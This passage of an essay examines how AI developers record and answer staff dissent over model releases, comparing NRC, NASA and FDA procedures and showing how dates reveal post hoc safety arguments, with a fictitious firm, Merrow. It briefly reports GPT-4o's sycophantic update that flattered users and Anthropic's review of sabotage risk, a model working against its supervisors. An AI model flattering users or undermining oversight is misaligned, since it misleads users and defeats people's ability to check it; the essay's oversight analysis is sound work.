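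Internal records would also show how a threshold changed. Anthropic disclosed the new figure for its virus trial and gave a reason, but a reviewer would want to know whether staff chose the figure before or after they saw the scores. The research threshold has changed too. By July 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic was asking whether the model was close to substituting for its researchers and whether AI had dramatically accelerated progress. The second question covers a gap that METR had pointed out, since AI could greatly speed up research while people still set the direction. The new wording may well be better, but a reviewer would still want to see how the model would have fared under the old wording.

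The published version also leaves out how much expert opinions varied. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional warning levels for three new biology tests, but it gives only the levels it settled on. For a test on predicting how mutations affect a protein, the level is 0.60, and Astra's best score was 0.40. That score is comfortably below the level if all 14 experts suggested figures near 0.60, but if three or four suggested 0.40, those experts would have considered the level reached.

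Records of how staff ran the tests could also matter. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company thought the risk was small but warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A log of those changes, and of who checked them, would let someone else judge the risk.

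Working papers can help the developer's case too. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of its report, examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 had made, and results from monitoring for signs of faster research. METR found that some of this material meaningfully strengthened the argument that the risk was low, though it still wanted evidence from outside the company. The survey form weakened the argument because it showed that the "0 of 16" result was weaker evidence than it seems.

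The most interesting document on Astra would be whatever the Safety Advisory Group wrote about Irregular's results. OpenAI published those results next to its own and ruled that Astra had met the threshold. It didn't say how much weight it gave the failures against fully hardened targets, or whether anyone in the group had argued that Astra belonged one level lower.

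## How objections are recorded, answered and overruled

No published rule required OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to record or answer the argument that Astra belonged a level lower, if anyone in the group made it. Some government agencies that make dangerous technical decisions have had such rules for decades. The rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, are among the most detailed.

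### The NRC's procedure

An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur with it and give written reasons. Once the agency has adopted a position, she can file a differing professional opinion, or DPO. The NRC's directive on DPOs (2023) lets contractors and nearly all employees file one, though contractors can't appeal. The exceptions are the commissioners, some of their confidential staff, and lawyers who represent the agency in the matter under dispute.

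The objector fills in an NRC form describing the position she disagrees with, her reasons, what could happen if the agency keeps its position, and what it should do instead. She also rates the issue as high, medium or low for urgency, safety significance and complexity. The NRC asks her to leave out people's names and anything derogatory, which should make the document easier to share later.

A programme manager checks that the objection qualifies and may first try to settle it informally. If that fails, the agency sets up a panel, usually of three experts, and normally picks one of them from a list the objector supplies. The chair can't be her supervisor, and as far as possible nobody on the panel should have helped to form the position she is challenging. The panel then writes a short summary of her concerns and asks her to agree to it. This step makes it harder for the panel to answer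 a slightly different objection from the one she made.

The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and has an obvious interest in upholding it. The NRC partly makes up for this by requiring a written decision detailed enough for "an independent reader" to understand its basis. A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's most senior manager. If the employee appeals, the head of office must write a statement defending the decision on the contested points.

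While a case is open, only people who need the papers may see them. After it closes, the agency keeps the file for 30 years and posts the case on an internal website so that other staff can learn the outcome. The objector can ask for publication, but managers decide. Outsiders can request the file under freedom of information law. The NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010), one of the public files, concerns how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue and includes the manager's statement of views on the appeal.

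The NRC also requires staff to attach the DPO case file to any document sent to the commissioners that has a DPO associated with it. At Merrow, the equivalent would have been to give the chief executive the test lead's page along with the minutes on 12 March.

Managers may not punish anyone for filing, and those who do can face discipline. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to file for her and keep her name from everyone else in the process, though the NRC warns that this may not always work. In return, she must carry out any work that follows from the decision, even if she still thinks it is wrong.

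### What happened to people who objected

Staff filed 28 DPOs between 2004 and 2014, according to the NRC (2014). By then the agency had issued 24 decisions, and one employee had withdrawn an objection. In an agency-wide survey, 15 per cent of employees said they would be unwilling to use the process. The NRC found this encouraging because so few employees had direct experience of the process.

People who had objected were less positive. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described a survey in which three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after raising objections. A quarter thought the agency had passed them over for promotion, and only 32 per cent felt that anyone had fully considered their views before the decision. Staff file few objections, so the figures may come from a small number of people,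 and those whose objections failed may see a fair review as retaliation. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews.

A later NRC study of reprisals has even smaller numbers. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that every respondent in 2016 reported negative consequences from filing a DPO, but acknowledged that "every respondent" might mean one worker.

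It is hard to tell from numbers like these whether a dissent procedure works. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, concluded that the number of filings doesn't measure effectiveness because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A fall might mean managers had started to listen earlier, or that staff had given up. The managers and staff Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because it values giving its staff a formal reply.

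The procedures have also been slow. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for resolving a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Objections to drafts had been taking 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. It tried the faster process on two objections to drafts and finished them in an average of 7.5 days. Staff use the two routes about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) quotes the agency's executive director for operations, Mike King, as saying that many of the issues "are not all that safety significant".

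A dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona illustrates the case for answering objections quickly. One of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test, and the reactor's licence allowed only ten days of operation without it. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how the owner asked to run the reactor for up to 21 days, then up to 62, and how NRC staff filed DPOs against the agency's approval. The target for answering a DPO is 135 business days, so an answer could arrive months after the reactor had finished running on one generator.

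Under the reform, the NRC ranks each objection by safety significance at the start and gives the less significant ones fewer resources. But people often object because they think their colleagues have underestimated a danger, so whoever does the ranking may settle part of the dispute before a panel has looked at it.

Speed would matter even more to an AI developer. Merrow's test lead objected on 10 March and the company launched on the 17th. Even under the NRC's new targets, an answer would have come a week or two after the launch unless Merrow had delayed it. The test lead got a reply within a day, but it came from the chair of the committee that had outvoted her, and she had no one to appeal to.

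### NASA and the FDA

NASA changed how it handles dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't get them. NASA then gave its engineers a line of authority separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, so that engineers can raise a safety concern without depending on the managers whose schedule might slip.

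NASA staff who disagree with a decision can either accept it and support it fully or ask for a formal dissent. If they dissent, both sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations, and send it to the next level of management. The advantage over the NRC's form is that the person who decides receives one account of the facts instead of two, but the two sides need to cooperate to some extent to write it. NASA offers little evidence on how well the process works. Harrison compared several organisations and found that NASA's only performance measures for it were questions in staff surveys.

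The same comparison includes the drug centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where anyone who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. The memos over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, became public in 2016. Patients with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. In 12 boys who took the drug for 48 weeks, average dystrophin rose from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the normal level.

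The FDA's reviewers recommended against approval. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the application, thought the increase was too small to predict that patients would benefit. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, judged the increase reasonably likely to predict a benefit, which is the legal test for accelerated approval, and overruled him. Unger appealed, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, let her decision stand, and the FDA approved the drug in September. It then published the reviewers' objections, Unger's appeal, Woodcock's reasons and Califf's ruling.

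Anyone can now see from the published file that the two sides accepted the same measurement but disagreed about what such a small rise could do for a patient. Doctors, insurers and other scientists could then continue the argument. The file doesn't establish who was right, and its publication made both Unger's and Woodcock's names and positions on an emotional case public. But after such a publication, a company would find it hard to claim that the evidence had persuaded everyone.

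### The critique of Anthropic's sabotage report

The closest thing to this at an AI developer is an internal review that Anthropic published in 2025. It examined the company's report on sabotage, the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would work against the people using or supervising it and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called the report a pilot for the kind of argument it expects to need for more capable models. The company asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and the outside evaluator METR to review the report, and published both reviews.

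The internal team had the same information as the people who wrote the report. It checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results and wrote a critique. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said that the team "disagreed on some of our framings but agreed with the conclusion" that the risk was very low. METR, which received an unredacted draft of the critique, reached the same conclusion.

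Anthropic answered both reviews in the post that accompanied the report. It wrote that it largely agreed with them but did not endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements. It listed some possible improvements in an appendix and published the report without waiting for consensus. This is unusually frank for a company, but the reply is general. The NRC would expect more from its managers, because a reader who wants to know why Anthropic rejected a particular concern needs an answer to that concern.

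The exercise was also easier than a real dispute over a release. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and did not finalise the report until October. It had ruled that the model was below the threshold that required such a report, so no decision under its policy depended on the report. The critics agreed with the conclusion, so nobody had to overrule them. Anthropic has since repeated the practice. METR (2026) again received a draft of the team's review when it examined the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic treated as in a grey zone. The practice would face a much harder test if the team concluded that Anthropic should not release a model.

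### The testers' doubts about GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and published an account of the mistake a few days later.

According to that account, the automated tests and a small user trial of the new version looked good, but some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and wrote afterwards that this had been the wrong call. It also admitted that none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

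According to OpenAI, nobody specifically raised sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Their doubts were vague and the figures in favour of launch were precise, so most product teams would probably have gone with the figures. A procedure like the NRC's might have helped by making testers spell out what they thought would go wrong, but it might also have deterred testers who had only a feeling and didn't want to fill in a form about it.

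OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good. But its account of the failure is a summary written afterwards. The testers' original notes would show how many of them had doubts, how strongly they put them, and whether anyone replied. A reviewer would also want the notes for earlier updates, because if testers said something felt off before almost every release, the April warning was much less informative than it now seems.

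### Whistleblowing policies

AI developers have done more to write rules for whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing or a hidden danger to someone outside their own chain of command. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators, which OpenAI denied. The company published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy was general and offered few specific protections. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. When the article appeared in late 2025, Anthropic was about to publish its own policy.

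Karl Koch, the founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish how often staff use these channels and what comes of their reports. OpenAI had not committed to doing so by then. The figures would be useful but, like the NRC's counts, hard to interpret, since a year with no reports could be a good or a bad sign.

California's SB 53 legally protects some staff at AI developers when they report dangers. Its protections are narrower than those in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and it sets a higher threshold for the information that staff can safely disclose. Laws and policies like these matter in serious cases but don't help much with ordinary disagreements. Merrow's test lead had no wrongdoing to report, and would have needed someone outside the committee to hear her argument before the launch.

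### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whose open letter warned of fear among their former colleagues. All three had been outspoken. Balesni had written a proposal in August for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak, the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

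Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information described a design that made the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model harder to follow. OpenAI began a leak investigation and suspected the three researchers of giving secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with him to disappear. A week later the company called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

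OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information and that their safety views had nothing to do with it. Its statement, reproduced by Financial Express, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

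The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". He said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak said he had received no details and nothing in writing. Wang said the company had told her she was dismissed over her access to an executive's inbox, which she had once needed for work and had asked the IT department to remove. She said she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

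Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI may have evidence that it doesn't want to publish for privacy or secrecy reasons, and a company has to be able to act on leaks even when the people involved are critics. But it has given the public only general descriptions of the misconduct, and if Korbak is right, it gave him little more. OpenAI could have given each of the three a written explanation with very little effort, and an independent person could have checked it against the investigators' file.

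The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. The NRC defines a chilling effect as a condition in which people reasonably perceive that someone is suppressing or discouraging dissent, or will punish it, so it can exist without any retaliation. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand and comes from an interested party, but it is plausible, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. He has asked companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help whichever account is true.

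### What the file can prove

The record of an overruled objection proves that somebody raised a particular concern by a particular date. A reply also proves that someone in charge had read the concern, and gives their stated reasons for rejecting it. The company can't later claim that nobody had thought of the problem.

A recorded objection doesn't prove that the objector was right or that the decision was careless. Merrow's test lead and the chair each had a good point, the test lead about careful prompts and the chair about the hints. A committee that heard a strong objection and answered it may well have worked harder than one that heard none. This is difficult to remember after a disaster, when investigators search the records and usually find a warning. Nobody searches the records of the releases that went well, but a reviewer would also need to see the objections to those releases to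 learn whether the people who warned had good judgement.

The quality of the reply is often better evidence than the objection itself of whether the committee considered the objector's main point. A reply that mentions only the launch date suggests that it didn't, though someone may have given a fuller answer in conversation.

A file with no dissent is ambiguous even where nobody was afraid to object, because people may have disagreed and settled the matter by talking. The NRC encourages such discussions and doesn't require anyone to record them. If an NRC employee withdraws an objection after an informal settlement, the agency keeps the papers but doesn't post them on its internal website. Even at the NRC, where the procedure is well established, the great majority of decisions have no formal objection.

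Staff who think it pointless or risky to object on paper may go to journalists instead. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release and that some insiders wanted new training to stop. They may have filed the same objections internally, but a reviewer who found none on file would have good reason to ask why.

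A reviewer can narrow down the possibilities by comparing the file with drafts, test results and the files of earlier releases. A file with no recorded disagreement is suspicious if the test results were borderline, as they were for Opus 4.6. An anonymous survey or interviews with the people who ran the tests can also help, but interviews only work if staff are willing to talk. Wang said in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that she worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

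## Telling from dates whether the safety argument came before the decision

Missing objections are harder to interpret than dates, because people leave objections out of a file for many reasons, good and bad. Most documents are dated, and several teams usually keep records of the same event, so a reviewer who puts the file in date order can often see whether the safety argument existed when the company decided to deploy or whether someone wrote it afterwards to fit the decision.

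The reviewer first finds the date when the company was in practice committed to the release, which is rarely the date of formal approval. Merrow's chief executive approved Merrow 4 on 12 March, but the company had promised it to a large customer by 20 February. Signed contracts, announced launch dates and invitations to journalists all make a release harder to stop, so the reviewer asks what the company would have lost by backing out of each. If the customer's contract let Merrow postpone for safety reasons at no charge, then on 20 February the company had a plan but was not yet committed to it.

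The next step is to work out whether everything else came before or after that point: the tests and their results, the first draft of the safety report, any change to a threshold or warning level, and each approval. Changes to thresholds need particular care. For example, a reviewer would have much less confidence in Anthropic's new warning level for its virus trial if staff had set it after seeing the scores.

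The reviewer then asks whether any finding changed the plan. A bad result might have delayed the launch, restricted it to fewer customers, or led to another round of tests. To answer this, the reviewer needs the schedules from before and after the finding, so someone has to have kept the old one.

Finally, the reviewer compares the reasons people gave at different times. Reasons often change because the evidence does, and that is healthy. It is more worrying if people replace their reasons but keep the same conclusion, or change the conclusion without new evidence. Merrow's draft went from "cannot rule out" to "does not reach" between 4 and 6 March, and no new test result arrived in those two days.

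### Merrow's dates in numbers

A reviewer can put rough numbers on how much the dates prove. Merrow's file has two possible explanations. Either the safety argument shaped the decision, meaning that the company would have acted differently if the argument had come out badly, or the argument was made to justify a decision already taken. For each clue, the reviewer estimates how probable it would be under each explanation and divides one probability by the other. The result, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the clue favours one explanation over the other. Merrow and all the figures here are fictitious.

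Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds that the safety argument shaped the decision. Merrow's first draft dates from 4 March, after the company had promised the model to its customer. Busy people often write up their reasoning late, so the reviewer gives a late draft a probability of 0.3 if the argument shaped the decision, and 0.9 if it didn't. The odds are now three to one that the argument did not shape the decision.

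The launch date and the list of customers also stayed the same throughout. The reviewer puts the probability of this at 0.5 if the argument shaped the decision, since many models pass their tests and need no changes, and at 0.95 if it didn't. Multiplying the previous odds of 3 to 1 by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.9, gives odds of 5.7 to 1, or a probability of about 85 per cent, that the argument was post hoc.

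Merrow's minutes record that the committee asked for a filter on biology questions, but not why. Suppose one member's handwritten notes show that the committee added it because of an objection the test lead raised at the meeting. The probability of finding an objection that led to a new safeguard might be 0.4 if the safety argument shaped the decision and 0.1 if the argument was post hoc. This clue, by contrast, is evidence against a post hoc argument, and it cuts the odds of one to a quarter of what they were.

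| Clue | Probability if the argument shaped the decision | Probability if it was post hoc | Odds for post hoc after this clue | Probability of post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| First draft came after the commitment | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| No finding changed the launch date or customers | 0.5 | 0.95 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
| An objection led to a new safeguard | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |

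A reviewer without those notes would have stopped at 85 per cent, so one page of the deliberation record made a large difference in the company's favour.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that once the reviewer knows which explanation is true, learning one clue doesn't make another more or less likely. Merrow's clues probably fail this condition, because a rushed team that writes its drafts late also has less time to change its plans, even if it takes the tests seriously. Suppose that among honest companies with late drafts, the chance of an unchanged plan is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The first two clues then put the probability that the argument was post hoc at 78 per cent instead of 85, and the objection lowers it to 47 instead of 59. The result also depends on the reviewer's starting estimate. With the original ratios, a reviewer who initially believed that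 only one in five such arguments was post hoc would finish at 26 per cent.

The calculation is useful because it makes a reviewer state the assumptions and see which one the answer depends on, but nobody should quote 59 per cent as a finding. With Merrow, the reviewer would next find out how often the company writes its drafts late.

### Finding the real date of a decision

American courts examined the dates behind a government decision in a dispute over the 2020 census. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the census would include a question about citizenship. His one stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. The papers that the government first gave the court seemed to support this, since the Justice Department had sent its request in December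 2017, three months before the announcement.

The order of events looked different once more of the file came out. Ross added a memo stating that he had begun to consider the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. His opponents argued that the file was incomplete, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal papers. According to the US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the papers connected that work with voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from two other bodies, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights staff became interested only after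 Ross had contacted the Attorney General, and their letter drew heavily on material from Ross's department.

Five of the nine justices concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the department. They accepted that a new head of department may arrive with a preference and then look for support, and they found no single step improper. They objected that the only reason Ross gave did not explain what he had done. So an early commitment doesn't by itself make an argument post hoc. A developer that hopes to launch in March and then tests whether it can do so safely is behaving normally.

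Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point with two colleagues, thought the same dates proved much less. He argued that a court could call the stated reason a pretext only if it had played no part in the decision, and that the evidence suggested at most that Ross had several reasons. Ross had at first favoured simply adding the question, while the Census Bureau wanted to get the data from existing government records. Ross ended up combining the two, which Thomas took as proof that he had listened to the Bureau.

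Ross probably had listened, but the combined plan still put the disputed question on the census. When a finding changes a plan, a reviewer should check that it changed the disputed part. Merrow's filter does reasonably well here because it limits the kind of help that worried the test lead.

Thomas also warned that a judge inclined to distrust the government could pin the facts to a corkboard and join them with string into an "eye-catching conspiracy web". The same warning applies to anyone who has to read thousands of messages.

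### The tests before GPT-4o's launch

In the closest reported case at an AI developer, the evidence is mostly interviews with unnamed people. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) on OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o that May, the company's first major use of its new framework for catastrophic risks. Three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three complained that nobody knew at that point whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers then did the evaluations in a single week.

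OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future. A representative of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week had been enough but that the timing had been "squeezed". He said he had agreed a fallback plan in April with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He added that his team had done dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities.

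Both accounts could be true. The fixed date and the party suggest that OpenAI was committed to launching something in May. If the fallback plan was real, the company wasn't committed to the newest version, and the party could have gone ahead with either version. A reviewer would therefore want any records from April, including what would have counted as alarming and whether engineers had the earlier version ready to release.

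OpenAI launched the version it had planned to, but this is weak evidence of a post hoc argument, because many of the employees who were unhappy with the process had expected the model to pass, and the tests may never have produced a result that forced a choice. The team's warning to the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results is more troubling, because a fallback plan is only useful if somebody has time to notice the problem that should trigger it.

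### A safety case that assumed the answer

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod was written decades after the decision it supported. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The official Nimrod Review of 2009, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, found that the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the Review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

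Haddon-Cave, who wrote the Review, discussed the safety case in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He recalled that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40 per cent of the risks were still open or lacked proper safeguards, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. He called such military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they argued that an aircraft was safe and didn't examine why it might be unsafe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the Review called the work "archaeological". Staff dug up old design documents that supported the conclusion when they should have been looking for gaps.

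A late safety argument can still save lives if the people writing it are ready to find a problem. The Nimrod's design dated from the 1960s, so any safety case written in 2001 had to come after it, but the Review concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The Nimrod team assumed that there was no problem to find. Signs of the same attitude at an AI developer include a risk list that contains only risks the company has already dealt with, items still open on the day of approval, and test staff who never saw the safety report. Merrow's file has one such open item, because nobody recorded whether the filter worked.

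Haddon-Cave shared the concern of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, that it does no good to "reverse engineer" the safety case that someone should have produced during development. They thought anyone writing a late case should look for the hazards that exist now and decide which need action. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. A developer that released a model first and is only now writing its justification could follow the same advice, and put what it would still change at the top of the document.

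### Minutes approved in bulk

Committees usually approve minutes at their next meeting. In a Delaware case, a committee approved four months of minutes in one day, after shareholders had sued (Leo Strine's 2007 opinion in *In re Netsmart Technologies, Inc. Shareholders Litigation*).

In November 2006 Netsmart, which sold software to mental health and addiction clinics, agreed to sell itself to two private equity firms for $115 million. Shareholders complained that the directors had never approached larger health software companies, which might have paid more. In the document it sent to shareholders before their vote, Netsmart said the board had considered approaching such companies at a meeting on 19 May. It said the board rejected the idea because these buyers would find Netsmart's market too narrow or lack the means to buy it, and because a leak could harm sales.

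Strine found no credible evidence for this account. Nobody had taken minutes on 19 May, and the directors remembered the meeting poorly. In slides for that day, the company's bankers had recommended exploring a sale to a larger company as well as to private equity. To show that larger companies weren't interested, the company relied on the chief executive's occasional conversations over about seven years and on cold calls in which the bankers had mentioned Netsmart along with other names.

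Netsmart announced the sale on 20 November, and several lawsuits followed within the week. On 21 December the committee of independent directors approved the minutes of ten meetings, the earliest from 10 August. Strine called this "not confidence-inspiring". By then the committee members knew what shareholders were accusing them of, and the company filed a first version of its explanation to shareholders that same day.

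Strine still used several of the minutes to establish that the committee had met without the chief executive to approve the terms of the sale. He concluded that its auction among private equity firms had apparently not harmed shareholders. The auction had also left other evidence, including bids on known dates from four firms. No such evidence supported the board's account of why it had ignored larger software companies, and he found that the shareholders would probably win on that point. He let the sale go ahead but postponed the vote until Netsmart had given shareholders fuller information.

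Late minutes are therefore weaker evidence, and a reviewer should check them against a source their writers didn't control. The opinion gives the date the minutes were approved, but somebody may have written them much earlier. At Merrow, the minutes of 9 March record that the committee discussed both test runs. A reviewer would want to know whether the chair approved those minutes that week or on 16 March, when the second run was dropped from the final report. Topics missing from minutes can matter just as much, as they did when shareholders sued Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX.

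### Innocent reasons for awkward dates

Most people work out an argument before they write it down, as Merrow's committee did. A reviewer who read only the final report would wrongly conclude that the argument came after the chief executive's approval. For practical reasons, companies also tend to set launch dates before testing. OpenAI could hardly have booked evaluators in several cities without some idea of when it would need them.

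The reasons given for a decision can also change legitimately. OpenAI's view of Astra hardened during August 2026 while the company continued testing the model, and a change to a warning level may only correct a bad test. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that nobody updated once they were finished, so a document that stays unchanged through months of new evidence should also worry a reviewer.

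Some safety arguments, such as Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, were openly made after the release, so they clearly were not the basis for it.

To tell these cases from a post hoc argument, a reviewer can look at what happened just before each change. If a new test result arrived and the authors changed both their reasons and their conclusion, they were probably responding to the evidence. At Merrow, the wording changed after a margin comment from the head of product. The reviewer can also check earlier releases, since a late draft is more telling at a company that usually writes its drafts early than at one that always writes them two weeks late.

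### Staged records and time stamps

If reviewers start to judge companies by the dates on their documents, companies will learn which dates look good, and the easiest way to get them is to write a placeholder draft months before the launch. With the figures used for Merrow, an early draft is seven times as likely if the argument shaped the decision (probability 0.7) as if it was written to justify a decision already made (0.1). If staff who have already made up their minds start filing placeholders and the 0.1 rises to 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.4 and an early draft is very weak evidence.

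A company could also hold its formal decision meeting the day after it finishes the safety report, so that on paper every document predates the decision. This is why the reviewer has to look for when the company committed in practice. Engineers might build a safeguard in January and hold it back until somebody objects in March, so that the company appears to have responded. Staff could ask a friendly expert to request or recommend what they already plan to do, much as Ross's department did with the Justice Department. They could also hold the real discussion by telephone or delete the messages afterwards, though deleting them can get the company into legal trouble.

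Most of these tricks don't involve a false date, but they are hard to keep up across a whole company. A reviewer can compare the safety file with records that people made for other purposes, such as invoices from testing firms, customer contracts, calendar entries and the software's change history. The engineer who started writing Merrow's filter, for example, had no reason to think about how the date would look.

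Time-stamping makes it much harder to alter a document or its date afterwards. Staff put the document through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody can work out the text from the string, so the company can send the string to an outsider on the same day without revealing the document. A reviewer who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and compare the two strings. Anthropic could use this method to prove when it settled on a new warning level. If the minutes of Netsmart's committee existed in August, the committee could have proved it the same way.

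A time stamp proves only that a document existed by a certain date. The document may be older, and the people who made the decision may never have read it. A company can also put an accurate stamp on a placeholder draft that it never took seriously. It could even stamp two reports with opposite conclusions and later produce the convenient one. Numbering every stamp in sequence would make this harder, provided the company has to account for each number. Staff might also write fewer rough drafts if they knew the company would keep a permanent record of each one.

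### Whether an argument's history matters

A serious objection to all of this work is that an argument's soundness does not depend on its history. If Merrow's chair was right that the second run gave hints no novice would think of, then 58 per cent is the fairer score, even if the chair thought of this the night before the launch. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy.

The census case gives the objection some support. A different majority of the same court held that Ross's decision was reasonable on the evidence, and the five justices who found his reason contrived did not rule the decision invalid in substance. Justice Samuel Alito went further, writing that the courts have no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

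The Nimrod findings support it too. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors examined the process behind a safety case and neglected its substance. He quoted a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits tended to "chase paper trails". A reviewer with two weeks could easily spend them checking the dates of Merrow's drafts and never ask whether the filter works.

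When a reviewer has the model, the test and enough time, rerunning the test is better than reading the file.

Few reviewers have all three, and readers of a system card have none. Those readers see selected results, and the selection affects how strong the results are as evidence.

Suppose a model is over a danger threshold, but the test is noisy, so one run in five gives a score below it. A team that runs the test once and gets a low score has fairly good evidence that the model is safe. A team that has already decided to launch might repeat the test up to five times and publish the first low score. It would have a 67 per cent chance of getting one, even though the model is dangerous. The two teams could publish identical scores, and a reader could tell them apart only by checking the record of the runs.

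Developers who publish policies with capability thresholds also claim that a bad result would lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back, and the objection doesn't address this claim. Merrow 4 may be safe, but if the company decided on the launch before running the tests, customers have no reason to think that a bad result would stop Merrow 5. The order of events is some of the best evidence on this, because it can show whether a test result has ever changed a developer's plans.

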